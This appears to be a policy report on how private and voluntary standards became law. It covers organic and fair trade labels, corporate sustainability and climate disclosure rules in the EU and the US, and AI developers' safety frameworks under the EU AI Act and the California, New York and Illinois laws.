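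These laws don't require anyone to farm organically, but farmers who sell food as organic must follow the official rules, and in the United States all but the smallest sellers need a certificate. Private certifiers still inspect the farms, but they now need government accreditation. The law also added penalties that no private scheme could impose. In 2019 a federal court sentenced a Missouri farmer to ten years in prison for a fraud that involved selling more than $140 million of grain as organic. The fraud had gone on for years despite the inspections, so legal status made fraud punishable but did not make it easy to detect.

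The law probably helped the market by making the word "organic" more trustworthy, but it doesn't explain all of the market's growth. Hainmueller and colleagues report that American organic sales grew by around 20% a year between 1990 and 2002, a period almost entirely before the national rules took full effect.

### What the organic movement lost

Many organic farmers think they gave up control of their own standard to get this protection. The founders of organic farming cared about healthy soil, but the American rules allow certifiers to approve vegetables grown in containers or water rather than in the ground. Farmers who objected started the Real Organic Project in 2018 to certify farms that already have the government's certificate and meet stricter rules. They needed an extra label because an accredited certifier is not allowed to require stricter organic practices as a condition of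 using its own seal.

A new government can also change a standard that is written into law, whereas the members of a private association would argue over the change among themselves. The Department of Agriculture issued stronger animal welfare rules for organic farms in January 2017, withdrew them under a new administration in 2018 and issued a new version in 2023.

Public law can also strengthen private standards. The Global Organic Textile Standard is a private textile label that covers working conditions as well as organic fibre. Marx and Otteburn compared its successive versions since 2006 and found that its social rules expanded in response to due diligence laws. A private label that requires much more than the law may lose members to less strict competitors. When the law raises the minimum for everyone, the label can require more with less risk of losing them. In Europe, private organic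 associations can still set stricter rules for farmers than the official ones.

### Why one word and not the other

Ease of testing is the usual explanation for why organic became a legal term and fair trade did not, but it only partly explains the difference. An inspector can look at a field, read the records of what the farmer bought and send a sample to a laboratory, whereas "fair" sounds like a matter of opinion. But fair trade's central rule is a price on a contract, which is at least as easy to check as a pesticide ban, and evidence from Central America shows that buyers obeyed it.

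A more useful difference, which De Janvry and colleagues point out, is that organic certification changes how a farmer grows food, and the higher price covers the higher cost, while fair trade certification is meant to leave the farmer with more profit. Defining "organic" in law protects farmers who have spent money on a different method against competitors who have not. To define "fair trade", a government has to decide how much profit a grower deserves and who counts as deserving, the question that split the movement in 2011.

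Where the growers lived probably mattered too. American and European organic farmers lost sales to fraud and could complain to their own legislators, while coffee growers in Guatemala had no vote in Washington or Brussels. This is an inference from how the two movements developed, and nobody has tested it directly.

France is a partial exception. A 2005 law gave fair trade a legal basis, and a 2014 law set conditions for it. The buyer must commit to buying for at least three years, pay a price based on production costs and add money for a collective project. The 2014 law also extended the term to disadvantaged producers in rich countries, including French farmers. A government can therefore define fair trade in law. But the French law applies only to companies that call their trade fair, so other companies can pay growers as little as before.

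### The EU regulates labels in general

The EU has since chosen a broader approach, which regulates who may display a label but leaves schemes to define "fair". *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) bans sustainability labels unless they are based on a certification scheme or were established by a public authority. The scheme must publish its terms, and a competent third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the company using the label, must monitor compliance. The ban has applied since 27 September 2026 and covers social as well as environmental claims. Cooley's *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive* (2026) names Fairtrade, the Forest Stewardship Council and the Global Organic Textile Standard among the labels affected.

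A supermarket's own "responsibly grown" logo that nobody checks is now the clearest target for enforcement. Authorities don't have to show that such a logo misled anyone, because it is on a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The same directive bans vague claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate excellent environmental performance.

The law does much less about labels whose rules are weak but properly audited. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that the underlying consumer law does not regulate the "intrinsic characteristics" of products or companies, only how sellers present them to consumers. A scheme that requires little of farmers can therefore survive if an independent auditor confirms that they meet its requirements. The directive also does nothing about the excess of certified coffee, which arose under a scheme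 that already had independent inspections.

Enforcement has started unevenly. An EU directive binds companies only through national laws, which were due by 27 March 2026. In May the European Commission opened proceedings against 20 member states that had missed the deadline (Sandrin-Deforge, *EU Commission pushes for transposition of the EmpCo Directive on environmental claims*). Two days after the rules were supposed to apply, the law firm CMS (2026) listed six of the 18 European countries it tracks as having implemented them, including Germany and Italy but not France. Authorities in the late countries can still use older laws against misleading advertising. CosmeticOBS, a cosmetics trade publication, quotes a French consumer official saying that inspectors had always approached labels this way, although the law had never defined a label.

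National authorities have also agreed to be lenient about packaging printed or products made before the deadline. FoodDrinkEurope's *Joint statement on legacy stocks* (2026) welcomed the agreement as a response to industry's concerns. The agreement avoids throwing away usable goods, but some old labels will stay on shelves for a while.

Companies with honest claims complain instead that they would have no clear way to prove those claims, as Gros (2026) reported in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*. A companion proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have set rules for the evidence behind environmental claims, but negotiations stalled in June 2025.

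## Sustainability disclosure: written into law, then cut back

Large companies publish sustainability reports about their pollution, treatment of workers and the risks they face from climate change. Private bodies wrote the standards for these reports, and between 2014 and 2024 lawmakers and regulators in Europe, New Zealand and the United States wrote much of these standards into law. The EU has since exempted most of the companies it had planned to cover, the American federal rule never took effect, and a court has blocked much of what California required.

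### How an accurate report can mislead

Most climate reporting uses figures for greenhouse gas emissions, which accountants divide into three scopes. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Scope 1 emissions come from sources that the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 emissions come from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its suppliers and customers. For a chain of bakeries, emissions from burning gas in the ovens are Scope 1, those from generating power for the shop lights are Scope 2, and those from the wheat farms are Scope 3.

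A company that reports voluntarily can choose the figures that make it look good. Suppose the bakery chain emits 100,000 tonnes in a year when it bakes 100 million loaves, and 120,000 tonnes the next year, when it bakes 150 million. It can truthfully announce that it cut emissions per loaf by 20% without mentioning that its total emissions rose by 20%. It can also leave out emissions from the farms that grow its wheat, or stop publishing a figure in the year it gets worse. An auditor who checked only the published numbers would find nothing wrong.

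People also disagree about what the reports are for. A shareholder may want to know whether a flood could close a factory, while people living nearby want to know what the factory puts in the river. Accountants use "financial materiality" for matters that affect the company's value and "impact materiality" for the company's effects on others. EU law requires companies to report on both. Most other climate reporting laws cover only financial materiality.

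### Standards written outside government

An environmental research institute and Ceres, an American coalition of investors and environmental groups, started the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) in 1997. Its standards, first published in 2000, cover a company's effects on people and the environment.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central bankers and finance officials, created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015 for a different audience, investors who needed to judge climate risk. It drew the task force's members largely from banks, insurers and big companies. The TCFD's 2017 recommendations cover governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Under them, a company should explain which directors oversee climate risk, how a warmer climate or new climate policies could affect its business, how managers deal with the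 risk, and which numbers they use to track it.

Companies took up the recommendations quickly. Among the Russell 1000, an index of the largest American listed companies, the share whose reporting aligned with TCFD rose from 4% in 2019 to 60% in 2023, according to G&Institute's *G&A/ Ceres Research*. The task force disbanded in 2023, and the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) built the recommendations into its own climate standard. The ISSB is a newer private body, overseen by the same foundation that oversees the accounting rules used in most countries. It cannot compel anyone to use its standards, but by mid-2025 about three dozen jurisdictions had adopted them or were preparing to.

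For *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and colleagues trained a language model to recognise sentences that answered the TCFD recommendations, then ran it on the reports of more than 800 companies that had publicly backed the task force. They concluded that this backing was mostly "cheap talk". Companies wrote more about governance and risk management, which are easy to describe, than about strategy and metrics, where investors might learn how much money was at stake. Sorting sentences by topic does not show whether they are true, and some companies may have had little climate risk to report. But the pattern is what one would expect if companies choose what to reveal, and Bingler and colleagues thought only mandatory reporting would fix it.

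### Legislators borrow the text

The EU's first law on sustainability disclosure, a 2014 directive, covered about 11,700 companies, mostly listed firms, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. They had to report on the environment, workers, human rights and corruption, but could choose their reporting framework, and many used GRI. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 replaced that choice with detailed European standards, required an outside check of the report, and was meant to reach about 50,000 companies.

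New Zealand passed a law in 2021 requiring about 200 large financial institutions and listed companies to report along TCFD lines. Britain did the same for more than 1,300 large companies from April 2022. In the United States, the SEC adopted a climate rule in March 2024. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) lists its sections on governance, strategy, risk management, and targets and goals, which nearly match the TCFD's headings.

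California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 261 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The report must be consistent with the TCFD framework (Barnes & Thornburg's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge to California Climate Disclosure*). SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to disclose their emissions every year. They must calculate these emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (Beveridge & Diamond's *California Wins Key Victory in Ongoing Challenge to Its Climate Disclosure Laws*). The World Resources Institute and a business association first published this private accounting method in 2001.

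Borrowing existing standards saved legislators years of drafting and let them answer the complaint that the rules were untried. A court brief defending California's laws in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* described the TCFD standards as "business-designed". That was a fair point, but companies that accept a flexible standard voluntarily may still object when a regulator can fine them for applying it badly.

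### What mandatory reporting changed

Britain had already required listed companies to put their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports from 2013. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger, Reichelstein and colleagues (2021) compared the British companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe, before and after the change. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

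The result is surprising because the emissions data came from the EU's carbon trading system, which already published figures for each plant. The new law mainly made companies add up those figures and show shareholders the total. Because the data cover only European plants, they cannot show whether a company moved some of its emissions to another continent.

American mines provide similar evidence. The 2010 law that ordered the conflict minerals rule also required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the government already published those records online. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, but labour productivity also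 fell by about 0.9%.

Both results look much better than those of the conflict minerals rule, perhaps because companies had more control over the problem they were reporting. A mine owner can count injuries at its own mine and spend money to prevent them. A phone company has to ask its suppliers, and their suppliers, where its tantalum came from, and can do little about the answer except buy elsewhere. Scope 1 emissions are like the injuries because they come from a company's own operations, while Scope 3 emissions are like the tantalum because they depend on other companies and customers.

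In *Mandatory CSR and sustainability reporting*, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2021) reviewed the wider research. They expect mandates to change conduct when investors, customers or campaigners can use the information to pressure a company. They doubt that a common standard alone would make reports comparable, because companies keep a lot of discretion over how to apply it, and bland reports are hard to punish. Enforcement and outside checks therefore matter as much as the wording of the standard. The best evidence comes from narrow requirements such as the mine safety rule, so it may not hold for a report with hundreds of items.

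Even the agencies that many investors rely on to score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters reach different conclusions about the same company. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six of these agencies and found that the correlation between their ratings averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 for individual pairs. By contrast, credit ratings from different agencies agree almost perfectly.

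Berg and colleagues traced 56% of the disagreement to measurement. One agency might judge a company's labour practices by how many staff leave, and another by how many workers sue. A further 38% came from scope, where one agency counted a subject such as lobbying and another ignored it. Only 6% came from the weight each agency gave to the subjects, so an investor cannot fix the problem by reweighting the scores.

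Dane Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* that rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, although disclosure might be expected to reduce disagreement. Extra information gives the agencies more to interpret, and they don't agree on what a good company looks like. This weakens the case for long reports more than the case for a few standard figures.

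### Europe releases most of the companies

The first companies began publishing reports under the 2022 directive in early 2025. In February of that year, before anyone could have measured the reports' effects, the European Commission proposed exempting most of the companies covered by the directive. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had criticised the reporting rules in an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness. As part of the same retreat, the EU delayed the Deforestation Regulation twice.

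The result was the Omnibus I Directive, so called because it amends several laws at once. Negotiators agreed on the text on 9 December 2025, the European Parliament adopted it a week later, and the Council of the EU approved it on 24 February 2026, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. The directive entered into force on 18 March 2026. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to write the reporting changes into national law (Linklaters, *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU*, 2026).

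The table shows the main rules for EU companies. The earlier thresholds are those in Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*.

| EU law | Who has to report | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 directive | Mostly listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees | 11,700 |
| 2022 directive | Listed companies, and large companies that meet two of three tests: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million balance sheet | 50,000 |
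| 2026 omnibus | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover | 10,000 or fewer |

The last figure is an inference from Nexio Projects' *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026), which estimates that roughly 80% of the companies previously covered no longer have to report. The European Commission gave the same percentage for its original proposal, which had a much lower turnover threshold, so the final reduction is probably larger. Mandatory reporting in the EU may now cover fewer companies than it did under the 2014 directive, although those still covered must report in much more detail.

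In a country that had implemented the 2022 directive, a listed manufacturer with 600 employees and €200 million in turnover would have published its first report under the new standards in 2025, for the 2024 financial year. Mondaq's *The Omnibus saga comes to an end for now* explains that the government may now exempt such a company for 2025 and 2026. From 2027 the company is below the new threshold. It may have hired staff, bought software and paid an auditor for a single mandatory report.

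Companies that stay above the threshold also get lighter duties. Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive published* reports that the EU has dropped its planned standards for particular industries. Companies must still have their reports checked by an outside auditor, but legislators abandoned the plan to move from "limited" to "reasonable" assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest the report was wrong. Reasonable assurance is closer to an ordinary financial audit, in which the auditor gives a positive opinion. The European Commission was due to adopt simplified standards by 18 September 2026. Its technical advisory group had proposed removing 61% of the mandatory data points.

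The EU also allowed suppliers with up to 1,000 employees to refuse large companies' requests for sustainability information beyond what a voluntary standard for smaller companies contains. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* gives the aim as limiting the "trickle-down effect" of reporting on small businesses. Voluntary standards usually set out what a company should try to do, but this one also limits what a customer may insist on for its own report.

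In October 2025, New Zealand's government also announced plans to raise the reporting threshold for listed companies from NZ$60 million to NZ$1 billion in market value and to exempt investment funds entirely. Other countries, however, are still adopting the ISSB's standards.

### The American rule that never applied

Business groups and Republican-led states sued over the SEC's climate rule as soon as the commission adopted it, and the SEC put the rule on hold within a month. In March 2025, after a change of president gave the commission a Republican majority, it voted to stop defending the rule in court. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) adds that the SEC then told the court it did not intend to reconsider the rule. In September 2025 the court refused to decide the case until the SEC chose either to defend the rule or to repeal it.

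The SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule on 29 May 2026. *SEC Climate Rescission* (Dewey, 2026) sets out the SEC's two main arguments. The first is that Congress allowed the SEC to require only information comparable to the items already listed in the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, and climate disclosures go beyond that. The second is that climate reporting is far from the proper concerns of those laws, even if the SEC has the power to require it. The public comment period ended on 3 August 2026, and the SEC does not appear to have taken a final vote yet.

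The SEC approved the climate rule in 2024 by three votes to two. In 2026 the text was the same, but the commission had a new majority. Congress had never required the rule, so the SEC could start to undo it without asking Congress. The conflict minerals rule had more protection because Congress had ordered the SEC to write it, and it has survived more than a decade of complaints. Borrowing a tested, widely used standard made the climate rule easier to write but no harder to undo.

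### California's figures survive and its forecasts do not

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued to block both California laws on free-speech grounds. A federal appeals court put SB 261 on hold in November 2025. Miller Nash's *CARB Eases 2026 Climate Disclosure Enforcement* reports that the state then suspended enforcement and let companies file voluntarily. Disclosure under the law had therefore become voluntary again before the first deadline.

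By early May 2026, G&A Institute and Ceres had collected 154 voluntary reports. *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (The Dispute Index, 2026) gives the appeals court's estimate that the law covers 2,675 companies, so the reports represent about 6% of them. Other companies may have published climate reports elsewhere. Of those that filed, 92% described how their board oversees climate issues, but only 12% put a figure on the financial effects. They show the same preference for describing oversight that Bingler and colleagues found, even though companies that volunteer are probably keener than most.

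On 9 November 2026, the appeals court allowed California to require Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures but found that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court gave the state more freedom to require figures for a company's own operations because they are facts that matter to investors. The court also credited studies finding that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, close to the British estimate.

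The court stressed that no company had to "attribute culpability" when reporting these figures. In the conflict minerals case, by contrast, companies would have had to state that their products had not been found conflict free. The Scope 3 requirement failed because it concerns other businesses' conduct and would make companies rely on suppliers' answers or industry averages.

SB 261 failed because it requires predictions and opinions. A company has to judge how future laws, lawsuits or damage to its reputation might affect it. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the court regarded such judgments as "value-laden" and the subject as "politically fraught". All three judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, agreed on this point. The distinction is a problem for anyone who wants useful reports, since investors usually care more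 about future losses than about last year's emissions. It could also matter for laws that require AI developers to publish their own risk assessments.

The possibility of voluntary disclosure also helped persuade the court to block California's mandate after it had passed. The court reasoned that the state could have encouraged companies to disclose voluntarily, which would restrict speech less than forcing them to. In the political models of self-regulation, by contrast, a voluntary standard prevents a law from being passed by making campaigners less eager for one.

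The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due the day after the ruling. California had already postponed them by three months (Johnson (2026), in *California delays emissions reporting deadline by 3 months*), and its detailed regulation had been in force only since 12 October. The lower court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it cannot, the court could block the whole law, including the Scope 1 and 2 requirement. The ruling is also preliminary, since it concerns only whether to block the laws while the case continues. Either side could ask for a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court, and WilmerHale thought further review likely.

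### The case for the cuts

Supporters of the cuts argue that the rules cost a lot and gave investors little information they could not get elsewhere. Baker Tilly's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules* points out that American companies already have to disclose climate risks that are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and that rescinding the SEC's rule would not change that. *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, from the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, notes the SEC's concern about duplicating these requirements. West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission* gives an estimated saving of more than $7.9 billion. No company ever had to comply with the rule, so most of this is spending that companies would avoid in future.

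In Europe, the argument for cutting back disclosure is strongest for medium-sized companies. Emissions are concentrated in large companies and a few heavy industries, so exempting 80% of companies loses much less than 80% of the useful information. A firm with 300 employees may spend heavily on a report that hardly anyone reads. The research on voluntary reports also supports the critics. If most of the text is empty talk, investors lose little when it disappears.

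Public pension managers disagree, and told the SEC that the information is not always available without a mandate (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). The existing duty to disclose material risks lets each company decide what is material, so companies can again report selectively. Investors also can't compare two companies' emissions if only one company considers its emissions material.

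Besides cost, the two sides disagree about whether disclosure rules should change how companies behave. In announcing the proposal, the SEC (2026) said that disclosure rules should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". People who want companies to pollute less see an 8% fall in emissions as the best reason to require disclosure, while those who think securities law exists only to inform investors see it as evidence that the rule is doing something it shouldn't.

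The evidence supports cutting long narrative reports more than it supports cutting emissions figures. The British companies reduced their emissions after publishing a few numbers about their own operations, without measurable harm to their margins. The EU could have kept requiring a short list of such figures from the companies it exempted, but those companies have no duty to report anything under the directive. After 2027, researchers will be able to compare firms just above the new thresholds with firms just below them.

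## How AI companies' safety frameworks were written into law

Voluntary safety frameworks for AI became law unusually quickly. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and California made them compulsory for large developers two years later. By contrast, the Forest Stewardship Council was nearly 15 years old when the US Congress acted against imports of illegal timber. California, New York and Illinois have copied the form of the companies' frameworks into law but let the companies decide most of what to promise, while the EU has gone further.

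### The first frameworks

OpenAI followed Anthropic with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies tried to decide in advance what they would do if a new model turned out to be dangerous. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's early policy worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic named a dangerous ability, in this case giving significant help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make such a weapon.
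2. It tested new models for that ability, for example by comparing people who had a model's help with people who had only the internet.
3. If it could not rule the ability out, it had to add safeguards before release. These included filters against dangerous answers and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves and that a thief would need to copy it.

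Anthropic first applied these stronger safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. A less cautious company could have read the same test results differently, because each company sets its own threshold, designs its own test and judges the outcome.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies turned this practice into a joint pledge. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the pledge with eight bills, codes and proposals and finds it among the least demanding. CSIS suspects that the companies negotiated the text in the weeks before the summit.

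### Europe's duties and its voluntary code

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. These duties apply whether or not the developer has published a framework. They cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's AI Office can add smaller models that it considers risky enough. In May 2026, according to CSIS, public estimates put three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more above the EU's. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training, so the real numbers are probably higher.

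The act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a company that signs must write a framework, put it into practice and give it to the AI Office. It must also send the office a report on each model's risks by the time it releases the model in Europe. Signatories have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this helps to manage the risks.

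Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission promised signatories less paperwork. A company can legally refuse, but it must then prove compliance some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission. The Code therefore carries more legal weight than a forest certificate does under EU timber law, though a signatory can still break the act. In the summer of 2025 Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

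The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fines yet.

### Why California rejected one bill and signed another

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at such a law in California, SB 1047, went well beyond what companies had promised. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, required them to have a way to shut a model down completely, and made operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

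Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection doesn't explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, since SB 53 has the same computing threshold and puts its heaviest duties only on the companies with the most revenue. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes.

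The bills differ much more in what they demand. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report emphasised transparency. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented a new version of SB 53 based on the report's "trust, but verify" approach. The new version had no shutdown requirement and no general ban on releasing dangerous models. Anthropic supported the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three others wanted amendments.

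Legislators weakened even this bill before passing it. Besides cutting the maximum penalty by 90%, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to another analysis from the California Legislature. They also let companies submit risk assessments of internally used models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

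CSIS found that elsewhere, too, modest bills that mirrored what companies already did became law, while stricter ones failed or lost their strictest clauses. New York's bill, for example, lost a clause that would have stopped companies from deploying high-risk models. After California passed SB 53, legislators in New York and Massachusetts revised their bills to be more like it, which CSIS describes as a possible "lock-in effect".

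This pattern comes from a few bills whose sponsors borrowed from one another, so it is weaker evidence than if each state had written its bill independently. But we would expect it from the economics of self-regulation, since companies lose little from a law that requires what they already do.

### Three state laws from one template

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The law does not set those thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

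With each new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises the risk assessments it made under its framework and how far outsiders took part. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain the omissions as far as it safely can. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choice, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether it has followed its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

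Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York soon followed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. She had objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the act's text with text from California's law. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also repeats California's finding that frameworks were already an industry best practice.

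New York's version is stricter in places. Companies must describe their practices "in detail", and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The office must also approve any change to the three-month schedule for reports on internal use. But the act has no whistleblower protections for AI workers. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also notes that New York's act, unlike SB 53, expressly lets developers argue that someone else caused the harm.

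Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its law covers the same ten subjects and adds a yearly outside audit. The table compares the three state laws with the EU's rules.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the main duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
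| What the company publishes | Summaries, where they help to manage risk | Its framework and a report on each new model | The same as in California | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes, if it signed the Code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
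| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

In all three states, a company must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Private citizens cannot sue for the penalties.

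California's maximum fine is small for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes, while the EU's maximum fine for the same developer would be $600 million. California can fine each violation separately, and a public lawsuit from the state may hurt a company more than the fine. Still, a developer could easily afford California's fine if it skipped a test to release a model a week before a competitor.

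### The audit clause

Legislators in all three states considered requiring outsiders to check whether companies follow their frameworks, but only Illinois kept the requirement. The California Assembly added yearly audits to SB 53 in mid-2025, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the final vote, so California's law only makes companies describe how they use outside assessors.

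New York's audit clause lasted longer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed an annual independent audit among the act's requirements that December, but the March amendments do not include one. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

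Technology companies also lobbied hard in Illinois, but the NYU centre does not count Anthropic and OpenAI as part of that effort. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year, so the clause is less of a burden for it than for a competitor without such a review. This may have helped the clause survive, though it may have survived simply because concern about AI grew during 2026.

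The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but may not pay more for a favourable result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though possibly only at the developer's offices, and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and where it departed materially from the requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

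European officials and companies had the same argument over the Code of Practice. Companies complained that outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write the Code, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts.

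### A law that enforces whatever the company wrote

The main objection to the state laws is that they hold a company to its own promises, which can be weak. Suppose one developer promises in its framework never to release a model above a certain danger threshold until outside testers approve the safeguards, while another promises to consider the risks and take whatever measures it judges appropriate. If both release a model above that threshold without consulting anyone, the first has broken its framework and could face a $1 million penalty, while the second has probably complied.

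A better framework makes more precise promises, so it carries more legal risk, even if its developer behaved no worse than competitors. A company's lawyers would therefore advise against precise promises. A developer can also replace a demanding promise with an easier one, as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

The promises that legislators built on were already weak. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34%. Another assessment graded how well companies kept the Seoul commitments, and gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Campaigners chose the criteria for such ratings, and a company might reasonably disagree with them, but the states did not choose stricter criteria of their own.

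CSIS uses Anthropic's Mythos model to illustrate the lack of enforcement power. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. This was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but no authority could have required it. SB 53 would not have changed that unless Anthropic's framework required the restriction. The EU's law is stronger here because it requires companies to reduce serious risks, so a company can break the law even while fully following its own framework.

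Defenders of SB 53 reply that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, says that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they legislate early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies verify the companies' claims.

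There is a good argument for starting with disclosure. Some fixed safety rules become outdated, as the federal ban on ice in drinking water did, and AI changes much faster than workplace safety. Employees, journalists and competitors can also hold a company to its published framework. An Attorney General can act against a false statement about risk even if the framework is vague.

The law relies much more on trust than on verification. California receives incident reports and summaries that the companies write themselves, and it dropped the outside audit that would have checked them. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it learns enough about serious incidents, and they expect SB 53 to be a first step. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California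 agency that receives the reports. This is a reason for some caution about their conclusions but hardly a reason to dismiss them, because anyone with this expertise is likely to work for such an organisation eventually.

California may also have trouble demanding more detailed risk assessments. A developer could raise the same free-speech objection that led an appeals court to block the state's climate-risk law.

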